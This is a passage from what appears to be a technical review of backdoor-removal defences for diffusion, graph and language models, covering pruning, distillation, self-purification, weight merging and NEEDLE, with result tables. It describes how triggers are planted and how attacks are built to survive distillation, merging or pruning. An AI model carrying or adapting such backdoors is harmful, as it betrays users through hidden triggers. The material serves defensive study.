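Here x_t is an image without the trigger to which noise has been added, ε is that noise, and ε_θ′ and ε_θ are the noise predictions of the pruned and unpruned models. The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss. The second keeps the pruned model's predictions close to the unpruned model's, which should be normal on such images.

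The defender doesn't need real images. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,000 to 6,000 images generated by the suspect model, and using real images instead gave no significant improvement. For CIFAR10 models, finding and removing the channels took about a minute on one data-centre GPU and fine-tuning took about 40 minutes, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the models.

### What Diff-Cleanse removed and what it cost

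Jiang and colleagues compared their ranking with Diff-Pruning, which shrinks diffusion models by removing the channels that contribute least to normal output. Diff-Pruning doesn't use a trigger, so it is more similar to fine-pruning. The table shows changes from the backdoored model, with ASR changes in percentage points.

| Attack | Model and data | Change in ASR | FID increase, Diff-Pruning | FID increase, Diff-Cleanse |
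|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiff | Standard diffusion, CIFAR10 | −100 | 8.37 | 3.50 |
| BadDiff | Standard diffusion, CelebA-HQ | −100 | 8.03 | 3.14 |
| VillanDiff | Fast samplers, CIFAR10 | −96 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| VillanDiff | Fast samplers, CelebA-HQ | −93 | 6.82 | 3.99 |
| VillanDiff | Score-based model, CIFAR10 | −94 | 7.89 | 3.62 |
| VillanDiff | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | −96 | 6.45 | 3.83 |
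| TrojDiff | Standard sampler, CIFAR10 | −100 | 6.44 | 4.05 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM sampler, CIFAR10 | −91 | 8.49 | 2.84 |
| TrojDiff | Standard sampler, CelebA | −89 | 5.51 | 3.16 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM sampler, CelebA | −78 | 7.02 | 3.95 |

The table has one ASR column because the two methods have identical figures, a result of the test's design. For each method, Jiang and colleagues chose the smallest share of channels that removed the backdoor, so the table compares the side effects of removal, not the chance of success. A change of −78 points doesn't necessarily mean that 22% of the attack survived, because the backdoor may not have worked every time before pruning.

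Diff-Pruning degraded normal output more than Diff-Cleanse did. It had to remove 5% to 13% of the channels, and FID rose by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 3.5 for Diff-Cleanse. When Diff-Pruning removed only 2% of the channels, both normal output and the backdoor stayed largely intact.

The second term in the fine-tuning loss also helped image quality. In a separate test on eight groups of models, fine-tuning with the ordinary diffusion loss alone left FID an average of 5.3 points above its starting value, compared with 3.4 points for the full loss. The change in ASR was the same with both losses, so in these models pruning removed the backdoor and fine-tuning only repaired the images.

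A weak reconstruction of the trigger was enough to rank the channels. Even when the reconstructed pattern produced few target images, pruning the channels it activated brought the real trigger's ASR close to zero. But clean models also have natural triggers, so a defender could reconstruct a pattern unrelated to the backdoor and prune harmless channels.

In practice, it is hard to choose how much to prune. Jiang and colleagues could measure the attack success rate with the attacker's own trigger and stop at the smallest share that worked. A defender has only the reconstructed trigger, and would have to test with that or prune somewhat more than seems necessary.

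Jiang and colleagues also tested an attack designed to hide the responsible channels. The attacker adds a penalty during training for any difference between the model's activations on ordinary and triggered noise. With a small penalty, Diff-Cleanse still eliminated the backdoor, though FID worsened by 3 to 4 points. With a large penalty, the model's normal output deteriorated during training and the attack failed. The attack resembles the pruning-aware attack on classifiers, but defenders devised it and tested it on only one combination of trigger and target.

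### Why some pruned backdoors return

Jiang and colleagues found that backdoors tended to come back after what they call unstructured pruning followed by fine-tuning. The term usually means removing individual weights, but in their example it means setting whole channels to zero while leaving them in the network. They report that structured pruning, which deletes the channels and so changes the network's shape, prevented the backdoor from returning.

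One likely reason is that fine-tuning can make a zeroed channel's weights non-zero again unless the defender holds them at zero, whereas a deleted channel has no weights to train. The remaining channels could in principle relearn the backdoor, but fine-tuning on clean data provides little training signal for it.

The evidence for this is thin, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the backdoors returned and illustrate the problem with only one model. In that model, the backdoor changed instead of disappearing, and the target image began to appear even from ordinary noise. This is arguably worse than the original problem, since people who never use the trigger could now see the target. After fine-tuning, a defender who pruned by zeroing channels should therefore test the trigger and also check ordinary output for the target.

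### A backdoor that pruning only weakened

Pruning was much less successful in *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025). These models generate graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Training randomly changes the types of atoms and bonds instead of adding Gaussian noise, and the model learns to undo the changes.

The trigger is a group of three atoms joined by bonds that rarely occur in nature. During training, the attacker keeps this group in place through every noising step, and the triggered molecules end up in a different noise distribution from the clean ones. When generation starts from the attacker's distribution, the model tends to produce a chemically invalid molecule. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of molecules generated this way that are invalid. Clean validity is the share of ordinary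 output that obeys the rules of chemistry, such as limits on how many bonds an atom can form.

The backdoor is unusually persistent. On QM9, a collection of molecules with up to nine atoms, 100 epochs of clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate only from 100% to 98% or 99%. Wang, Karim and colleagues also trained the model to treat triggered molecules like clean ones, which a defender could do only with examples of triggered molecules. The attack success rate was still 98% or 99%.

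They also tested fine-pruning. With 10% pruned, the reported attack success rate was still 95%. With 20% pruned, it was 67%, and 97% of ordinary molecules were valid. With 30% pruned, it was 54%, but validity dropped to 86%. Judging by the validity figures, this test probably used QM9, where the backdoored model began at 97%.

Pruning up to 20% therefore seems to have barely lowered validity, but the backdoor still worked two times out of three. Going from 20% to 30% lowered the ASR by 13 percentage points and validity by 11. For every 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary molecules, the extra pruning prevented about 130 successful attacks and made about 110 more ordinary molecules invalid. A company that generates far more ordinary molecules than triggered ones would probably consider that a bad tradeoff.

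The ASR is also hard to interpret once pruning has damaged the model. The attacker's goal is an invalid molecule, and at 30% pruning, 14% of ordinary molecules are already invalid. A model with the same damage but no backdoor might have an ASR of around 14% instead of zero. Some of the remaining 54% may therefore come from general damage, though probably not most of it.

### Why the two diffusion results differ

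Diff-Cleanse removed image backdoors by deleting 1% or 2% of the channels, while fine-pruning left more than half of the graph attack working after removing 30%. One reason is probably that the methods choose what to prune differently. Standard fine-pruning selects the units that are least active on clean inputs. Many of these may be unrelated to the backdoor, and the method misses backdoor units that clean inputs also activate. Diff-Cleanse ranks channels by how much more they matter when a trigger is present, so it can find backdoor channels that are sometimes active on clean inputs.

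The ranking can't be the whole explanation, because Diff-Pruning doesn't use a trigger either, and it removed the image backdoors completely by pruning at most 13% of the channels. The graph backdoor seems more deeply embedded, perhaps because the attack keeps the trigger in place throughout the noising process, or because the network handles graphs instead of images. Trigger-guided pruning on a graph model would help separate these explanations, but neither group tried it.

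### Pruning language models

Ranking units by their activity on clean inputs is riskier for a language model because ordinary text is so varied. A unit that is inactive on a few thousand English prompts may be part of a backdoor, but it may also help the model write Finnish or answer questions about tax law. Deleting it could remove a rarely used skill, and the defender wouldn't notice unless a test covered that skill. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, so few units are completely inactive and there is no obvious cutoff for pruning.

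Pruning the smallest individual weights requires no sample prompts, but small weights have no special connection to a backdoor. Min and colleagues tested this kind of pruning as a comparison for CROW, the method that trains a model's layers to stay consistent with one another. Pruning weakened some backdoors but was less effective and less reliable than CROW.

The more recent *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* aims to find the neurons that matter most to the backdoor and prune those. If the original trigger stops working but the substitute words described in the same paper still work, the pruning may have removed the part that recognises one word and left the harmful behaviour in place.

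BD-VAX (Li and Kim, 2026) is meant for cases where the defender doesn't know the real trigger. The defender plants backdoors in copies of the model and compares the copies to locate the components that the backdoors use. The defender then treats the same components as suspect in the original model. Because the defender chose the triggers for the planted backdoors, they can examine how the copies respond to those triggers, which isn't possible with an unknown trigger.

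The approach depends on the real backdoor using the same components as the practice ones. That is plausible when both have the same purpose, such as making a chat model comply with harmful requests, because they may have to interfere with the same refusal behaviour. It is less likely when the attacker has designed the backdoor to share units with normal behaviour, or has planted it by editing a few weights directly. The defender could then prune the wrong components, damaging the model without removing its backdoor.

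## Can a clean model be rebuilt from the suspect model's outputs or from a clean relative?

A pruned network keeps most of the suspect model's weights, and the backdoor may survive in them. In distillation, the defender reuses none of those weights and instead trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the suspect model, the teacher, on ordinary inputs. If those inputs don't contain the trigger, the teacher outputs used for training won't include the backdoor's target output.

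For a generator, let G* be the suspect model and S the student, with weights θ. The defender draws ordinary noise Z and minimises

L(θ) = E‖S(Z; θ) − G*(Z)‖²

The student has to start from new random weights, because a copy of G* would already have zero loss. Elijah and SKD-CAG also train on the suspect model's outputs, but they repair its weights and need a trigger.

The defender doesn't need real images or a discriminator. The teacher's image is the single target for each noise vector, so training also avoids the instability of ordinary GAN training, in which two networks compete.

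### Distilling four backdoored generators

Rawat and colleagues tried this on their MNIST generators, using students with as many parameters as their teachers.

| Attack on the teacher | Teacher's TarDis | Student's TarDis | Student's ExpDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 979.8 | 12.2 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 2304.1 | 17.5 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 2314.3 | 24.1 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 1417.7 | 14.4 |

None of the students reproduces the devil's face. The closest of a million benign digits was about 1,820 away from it. When given the trigger, the ReD and ReX students produce outputs further away than that, as one would expect if they drew ordinary digits. The TrAIL and BAAAN students' outputs are closer, so they may still contain traces of the face.

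TrAIL and BAAAN were the hardest to clean, which doesn't surprise Rawat and colleagues because both attacks change the training algorithm itself. TrAIL's normal output may also have leaked the target to the student, since one of a million ordinary images from its generator was at a distance of only 882 from the target. BAAAN showed no such leak. Still, distillation substantially changed BAAAN's output on the trigger, which pruning half of a layer had left largely unchanged.

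The paper doesn't specify which model the students are compared with to compute ExpDis, but it is almost certainly the suspect generator, because TrAIL and BAAAN have no clean original. For ReD and ReX, the choice hardly matters because the suspect generators are so close to their clean originals.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If their values run from −1 to 1, as the size of the target distortions suggests, an ExpDis of 12.2 corresponds to a typical error of 0.12 per pixel, or 6% of the range, and 24.1 corresponds to about 9%. Digits with errors of that size are probably still readable, but the students don't copy their teachers closely. The ReD student differs from its teacher about 160 times as much as the teacher differs from the clean original. However, ExpDis also counts changes that don't make a digit worse, and there are no FID scores for the students to show whether quality fell.

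Rawat and colleagues call the results a moderate success and did not test the method on StyleGAN. They doubted that distillation would be practical for a model with 26 million parameters, which now looks pessimistic, since people routinely train much larger networks. They also raised a concern that still stands, that squared pixel error may be an adequate guide for small digits but a poor one for large, detailed faces.

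### When a student can inherit the backdoor

The argument for distillation fails if the trigger appears in the training inputs. A common word like "Please" will appear there, though a GAN's noise trigger almost never will.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models mostly did not pass from teacher to student during distillation, because attackers had chosen trigger words that rarely occur in normal text. They then built a backdoor meant to survive distillation. Its trigger combines several words that are each common in the data people are likely to use for distillation. The words rarely appear together, so the teacher seems normal, but each one on its own gives the student enough of a signal to learn the backdoor. If an attacker planned for distillation, a defender who distils the suspect model could therefore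 end up with a second backdoored model.

A student may also pick up behaviour from outputs that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. These traits appeared without a trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that a hidden backdoor would pass on in the same way. It is still a reason to be careful about starting the student from the same public model the attacker used, which defenders may want to do because training a language model from random weights is expensive.

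Distillation can also use a clean model as the teacher and the suspect model as the student. W2SDefense (2025) does this with language models. In *BackFlush* (2026), Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues retested it on three models and found that the attack success rate (ASR) was still between 44% and 60%. The student starts with the backdoor in its weights, so if the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the method has much the same weakness as clean fine-tuning.

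### Training a model on its own cleaned answers

If the defender has the poisoned training data, the suspect model can sometimes supply correct answers even for the triggered examples. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* for models that answer questions about images by filling in blanks. The defender doesn't need clean data, a second model, or knowledge of which examples are poisoned.

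These models divide an image into tokens, each represented by a vector. Their training teaches them to cope with missing tokens, so they can usually still answer when part of the image is hidden. If the hidden part contains the trigger, the answer should be normal. The method, called DiSP, has four steps:

1. For each training example, leave the whole answer blank and record the model's initial probabilities for the words in it.
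2. Estimate how much those probabilities would change if each image token were hidden.
3. Hide the tokens with the largest effect, and let the model write an answer without them.
4. Put that answer in the dataset in place of the old one, restore the full image, and fine-tune the model on the result.

The score for image token i in step 2 is

s_i = ½ Δe_iᵀ J_iᵀ F J_i Δe_i

Δe_i is the change in the token's vector when the defender hides it, and J_i describes how that change affects the model's scores for possible words. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of word probabilities, converts the change in scores into an approximate KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. A backdoored model tends to give the target a very high probability from the start, so the trigger's tokens should score highly.

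The fourth step pairs triggered images with normal answers, as a defender who knew the trigger would. Wan and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on only the clean examples, which they selected with a perfect filter that no real defender would have. They tested both methods on two models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa, with three backdoors. One makes the model refuse to answer, another inserts a fixed string, and the third makes it describe a dog as a boat. MMMU is a benchmark of university-level questions about images.

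| Model | Backdoor | ASR before | ASR, perfect filter | ASR, DiSP | MMMU score, before → after DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | Refusal | 98.5% | 95.0% | 1.0% | 48.4 → 49.4 |
| LLaDA-V | Inserted string | 92.5% | 74.5% | 0.5% | 49.6 → 49.2 |
| LLaDA-V | Dog as boat | 94.5% | 78.5% | 0.5% | 47.2 → 47.6 |
| LaViDa | Refusal | 93.5% | 59.5% | 1.5% | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| LaViDa | Inserted string | 93.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.9 → 43.0 |
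| LaViDa | Dog as boat | 90.0% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 41.3 → 41.3 |

The attack success rate (ASR) was high even with a perfect filter, whereas a model fine-tuned only on clean data had an ASR of zero. This suggests that the training with filtered data continued from the backdoored weights. If so, the result is another case of clean fine-tuning leaving a backdoor in place. Keeping the poisoned examples and correcting their answers worked better than removing them.

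The method has to hide the right tokens. When Wan and colleagues hid none, or hid them at random, the ASR stayed at 88% or higher because the model kept generating the attacker's answers as its own training data. The method also cut the ASR from 93% to 0.5% for a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, which might be expected to survive the masking. On LLaDA-V, the average score on six benchmarks fell by at most 0.12 points.

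Hiding too much of the image causes a different problem, because the model starts refusing questions and the defender then trains it on those unnecessary refusals. LLaDA-V kept about 90% of its benchmark score with 45% of the image tokens hidden, but with 75% hidden it began to refuse questions because too little of the image was visible. Wan and colleagues hid 30% of the tokens for LLaDA-V and 50% for LaViDa.

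The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because both the attacker and the defender trained only the projector, which translates image features into vectors the language model can use. A backdoor spread through the language model might be harder to remove. Hiding image tokens also wouldn't hide a trigger in the text.

### How averaging weakens a backdoor

A defender with a clean model of the same architecture can mix its weights with the suspect model's. In the simplest version, θ̃ holds the suspect weights, θ̂ holds the clean ones, and t is the clean model's share:

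θ_merge = tθ̂ + (1 − t)θ̃

Averaging the suspect model's weights with those of a clean relative usually makes sense only if both models descend from the same pretrained model. Two networks trained from different random weights may use corresponding units for unrelated things, in which case averaging their weights would produce nonsense.

Averaging has an advantage over clean fine-tuning because it changes every weight on which the two models differ, including the weights of units that only the trigger activates. Clean fine-tuning changes a weight only if clean data produce a gradient for it.

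But halving the weights doesn't necessarily halve the attack success rate. Suppose a model chooses between a normal answer, which scores 2, and the target, whose score equals one weight that the trigger activates. That weight is 6 in the suspect model and 0 in the clean one. The target's probability is 1/(1 + e^−(w − 2)), where w is the merged weight.

| Clean model's share, t | Merged weight, w | Probability of the target | Most likely answer |
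|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 98% | Target |
| 0.5 | 3 | 73% | Target |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 45% | Normal |
| 1 | 0 | 12% | Normal |

If the model always gives the most likely answer, an equal mix of the clean and suspect models leaves the attack success rate at 100%, even though it halves the weight behind the backdoor. The rate drops to zero only when the clean model's share passes two thirds.

With more layers, a backdoor can also weaken faster than its weights shrink. Suppose the score of 6 comes from a weight of 2 in one layer multiplied by a weight of 3 in the next, and both weights are zero in the clean model. An equal mix halves each weight, so the score falls to 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, a quarter of its original value, and the model gives the normal answer. Any useful skill that the suspect model has and the clean model lacks can weaken in the same way, so a defender who mixes in too much of the clean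 model may lose the skill that made the suspect model worth saving.

### Fine-Mixing and merging several models

Fine-Mixing (2022) mixes the suspect weights with the clean pretrained weights they were fine-tuned from, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset to restore the performance lost in mixing. This works only if the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. If the backdoor was already in the pretrained weights, both sets of weights contain it and mixing doesn't weaken it.

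Another approach merges the suspect model with several others. If n models contribute equally and only one has a particular backdoor, the change that planted it shrinks to 1/n of its size. Arora and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2024 and reported that the other models need not be entirely secure. That makes sense if each has a different backdoor, because merging dilutes them all. But a backdoor that every model inherited from the same poisoned base model would remain at full strength. Several models with the same architecture and task may also be hard to find, as Chen and colleagues point out.

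Rachapudi and colleagues retested both methods on Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. They also tested *Information Conflicts*, a 2024 method that shares five authors with *Lethe* and likewise merges in clean weights. Their table gives the range of results across the three models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, in this case simple children's stories, so lower is better.

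| Method | ASR | Accuracy without the trigger | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 91–98% | 5.5–5.8 |
| Fine-Mixing | 27–35% | 81–93% | 10.3–16.1 |
| Merging several models | 20–27% | 92–99% | 13.1–15.2 |
| Information Conflicts | 36–50% | 93–98% | 8.4–11.2 |

All three methods weakened the backdoor but left it working on at least a fifth of triggered inputs. Accuracy often held up while perplexity rose sharply, so a defender who checked only short-answer accuracy could miss damage to the model's general writing.

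Mixing also destroyed the models' watermarks, hidden signatures that let an owner prove where a model came from. A watermark resembles a harmless backdoor, with a secret trigger and a fixed response, so averaging weights can't selectively remove the backdoor and keep the watermark.

These figures come from a paper presenting a competing method, which reportedly reduced the attack success rate to about 1%. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the Llama and Qwen models, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

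### Lethe: training the clean relative

*Lethe* is for a company that has a pretrained model and training data but pays an outside firm to fine-tune the model. The company doesn't trust the model it gets back and can train on only a small part of the data itself. Chen and colleagues fine-tune the original pretrained model on 10% of the clean data using LoRA, add the LoRA weights into the full model, and merge the result with the suspect model. Yang and colleagues use a similar briefly trained relative, but they use it to find suspicious directions in the weights instead of averaging it with the suspect model.

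By default, *Lethe* mixes the models by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

θ_merge = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] θ̃ + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] θ̂

Here φ is the angle between θ̃ and θ̂, each treated as one long vector. For an equal mix and an angle of 10 degrees, each model's coefficient is 0.502, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. Two models fine-tuned from the same weights are probably close together, so the choice of method should matter little. In a comparison on Llama-2, the two methods had the same overall score, which combines ASR with normal performance.

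*Lethe* also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This doesn't repair the weights. On an emotion-classification task with a two-word trigger in Llama-2, the definitions alone reduced the attack success rate only from 100% to 98.2%. Merging alone reduced it to 12.9%, and using both reduced it to 3.1%. Fine-tuning on clean data left it at 100%.

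The next table gives results for the complete method on models that write free-form answers. GPT-4o judged the chat answers. Normal performance is the share of ordinary chat answers that GPT-4o rated as good or, for code, the share of programs that passed their tests.

| Model | Backdoor | ASR before → after | Normal performance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Harmful answers, trigger spread over a conversation | 65% → 9.5% | 71% → 73% |
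| Llama-2 | Same | 38% → 8% | 95% → 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | Same | 75% → 16% | 74% → 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | AutoPoison, planted with altered training answers | 5% → 0% | 93% → 79% |
| Llama-2 | Inserted line of code | 29% → 4% | 12.8% → 11.6% |

The fourth row is the worst tradeoff, because removing a backdoor that rarely worked lowered normal performance by 14 points. The chat tests used only 100 examples, so individual figures are rough. Another table in the paper gives 17% instead of 8% for what appears to be the same Llama-2 test.

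*Lethe*'s results are much better than those Rachapudi and colleagues found for *Information Conflicts*. Improvements to the method could explain some of the difference, but so could the different attacks and models. Each group also had reason to favour its own approach. *Lethe*'s low rates look promising, but no independent test has confirmed them.

Chen and colleagues also tested *Lethe* against an attacker who expects merging. The attacker trains a clean model and subtracts it from the backdoored one, so that merging a clean model back in partly cancels the subtraction. On the emotion task, *Lethe* still reduced the ASR to between 9% and 15% across five models, but Llama-2's final ASR was 15.3%, compared with 3.1% under the ordinary attack. The worked example suggests that an attacker could more simply strengthen the trigger. If its weight is 12 instead of 6, even a mix that is 80% clean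 leaves a score of 2.4, and the target still wins.

The method took about 20 to 35 minutes of training, compared with more than 150 for fine-tuning the suspect model, and merging barely changed the accuracy of a model that had no backdoor. A defender with the right clean model could therefore use it without first confirming that the suspect model has a backdoor.

The main obstacle to merging is the need for a clean model. If that model already does everything the suspect model is supposed to do, the defender can use it instead. Merging is most useful when the suspect model was trained from a trustworthy ancestor and has since learned something valuable. The evidence here comes entirely from language models, and Chen and colleagues leave images and speech to future work.

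## Can the backdoor be removed as a direction in the weights?

Merging a suspect model with a clean one changes every weight where the two differ, including weights that hold useful skills. A more selective approach is to find the internal activity the backdoor produces and edit the weights so the model can no longer produce that activity.

### How a behaviour can be a direction

A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

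A behaviour corresponds to a direction if the model's internal vectors shift in roughly the same way whenever the model shows that behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applies this idea to a chat model's refusals. It averages the vectors for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts separately, then takes the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction. Later work on backdoors borrows the paper's editing method.

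Suppose b is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix whose output a block adds to the residual stream. For an input z, the output Wz has a component bᵀWz along b. The edit replaces W with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Since bᵀb = 1, multiplying by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0. The edited matrix's output therefore has no component along b for any input, and its components at right angles to b are unchanged. Applying the edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and to any output biases, has the same effect as removing the direction from the activations on every run.

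Setting the component along b to zero doesn't necessarily restore normal behaviour, because ordinary activations may have a non-zero average along b. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the resulting vector may not be meaningful, and reports a model that produced nonsense after this kind of change.

### How NEEDLE makes the edit

Kim and colleagues adapted the edit to backdoors in a method called NEEDLE. The defender must already know the trigger, but doesn't need a clean model or the poisoned data. The paper is a preprint under peer review, and the results below all come from the group that designed the method.

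1. Take 100 ordinary prompts and make a triggered copy of each. Record the model's activations at each layer while it answers, and average them over all the generated tokens.
2. Subtract the ordinary average from the triggered average. Remove any part of the difference that is parallel to the ordinary average, then scale the result to length 1. This is the backdoor direction b for that layer.
3. Compare 100 refused and 100 answered harmful prompts to find the main refusal direction. Add the three directions that account for most of the remaining variation between the pairs. Together these form a four-dimensional refusal subspace, R.
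4. Edit the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks so that they write nothing along b but write the same amount as before in R.
5. Correct any change in refusal that the edit causes, then move to the next layer.

Step 2 probably reduces the risk of nonsense. It makes the ordinary activations average zero along b, so removing b moves triggered activations towards the ordinary ones.

Step 4 is necessary because b and R overlap. The plain edit would remove part of the model's ability to refuse harmful requests along with the backdoor. NEEDLE first calculates u, the part of b outside the refusal subspace, and makes the whole correction along u:

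u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the only refusal direction be r = (1, 0), and let one column of W be w = (1, 2). The component of w along b is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

| Edit | New column | Component along b | Component along r | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 | −0.32 | 2.2 |
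| Constrained | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 | 2.75 |

The plain edit subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which reverses the sign of the refusal component. For the constrained edit, u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so it subtracts (0, 0.8) × 2.2 / 0.64 = (0, 2.75). This leaves the refusal component unchanged but makes a larger change to the column, with length 2.75 instead of 2.2.

If c is the cosine similarity between b and the refusal subspace, the constrained change is 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as the plain one. This ratio grows without limit as c approaches 1, and if b lies entirely inside the subspace, no edit can satisfy both conditions.

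The correction in step 5 is needed because editing one layer changes the inputs to later layers. Kim and colleagues work through layers 12 to 34 in order. After editing each layer, they run the partly edited model and measure how much its refusal components have changed. They then use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a small addition to the MLP matrix that restores those components without writing anything along b.

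### How much the backdoor overlaps with refusal

Kim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal direction, averaged over the edited layers. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero.

| Backdoor's target | Gemma, one refusal direction | Gemma, four | Qwen, one refusal direction | Qwen, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
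| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Inserted line of code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

For the insult backdoors, most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so protecting that direction alone isn't enough. In one test on Gemma, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14.0 percentage points after the plain edit. The increase was 11.6 points with one refusal direction protected and 5.8 points with the full method.

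The extra three directions also affect refusal directly. Gemma refused 95% of a set of harmful prompts before any intervention. Deleting the main refusal direction from one layer's activations reduced this to 48%, and deleting only the other three reduced it to 27%. Deleting all four reduced it to 18%, while random changes of the same size as this deletion left refusal at 56% to 81%.

### NEEDLE's results against four other defences

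The main tests used two language models with about four billion parameters, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in separate copies of each model, one for each pairing of three target outputs with two triggers. The target outputs were the reply "You are stupid!", a fixed refusal, and a line of code containing a fake secret key. One trigger was the word "BadMagic", and the other was a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt.

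They compared NEEDLE with clean fine-tuning, overwriting (training on triggered prompts with normal answers), CROW and BD-VAX. To measure how much each defence changed ordinary output, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(v) is the backdoored model's probability for the next token v, and p′(v) is the repaired model's, then

KL = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / p′(v)]

The divergence is zero if the repair leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For example, if a model gives two words a 50% chance each and the repair changes this to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. A change to 90% and 10% gives about 0.51.

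The table shows averages over the attacks. Capability loss is the relative drop in scores on five general benchmarks, so a negative number is an improvement. The next column gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of 749 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | Defence | ASR | Capability loss | Harmful answers | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 99.5% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
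| Gemma | NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 0.54 |
| Gemma | Overwriting | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | None | 99.1% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen | NEEDLE | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | Clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 | 0.57 |
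| Qwen | Overwriting | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | CROW | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen | BD-VAX | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) on both models and changed ordinary output the least, as measured by average KL divergence. The KL averages seem to leave out the code backdoors, since they match the paper's detailed figures only for the other four attacks. NEEDLE's divergence on the code backdoors was also low, between 0.02 and 0.03.

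The apparent safety improvement on Qwen comes from a single attack, in which harmful answers fell from 57.0% to 28.5%. Across the other five attacks, harmful answers rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

The results for individual attacks give a less one-sided picture than the averages.

| Model | Target | Trigger | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Overwriting | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
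| Gemma | Insult | Word | 3% | 22.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Gemma | Insult | Year | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma | Refusal | Word | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 24.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemma | Refusal | Year | 6.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | Code | Word | 0% | 98% | 84% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemma | Code | Year | 0% | 95% | 91.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen | Insult | Word | 2% | 3.5% | 1% | 10.5% | 2% |
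| Qwen | Insult | Year | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Qwen | Refusal | Word | 11.5% | 92% | 0.5% | 92.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen | Refusal | Year | 15.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 93.5% | 3% |
| Qwen | Code | Word | 0% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 95.5% | 74% |
| Qwen | Code | Year | 0% | 99% | 90% | 87% | 33% |

Overwriting requires the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE, and it had a lower ASR on seven of the eight insult and refusal backdoors. NEEDLE's lead comes from the code backdoors, where the comparison looks unfair. Those backdoors respond to the trigger only in coding requests. Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts, but for overwriting they inserted the trigger into 100 general instructions. The model already answered most such prompts normally, so the training had little to correct. Overwriting with coding prompts might have worked much better.

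On Qwen, overwriting the refusal backdoors raised harmful answers by 17 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 3 for NEEDLE. NEEDLE was also least effective on these backdoors. This fits the geometry, because the defender is trying to remove one kind of refusal while preserving another, and with an overlap of 0.86 the constrained edit has to be about twice as large as the plain one.

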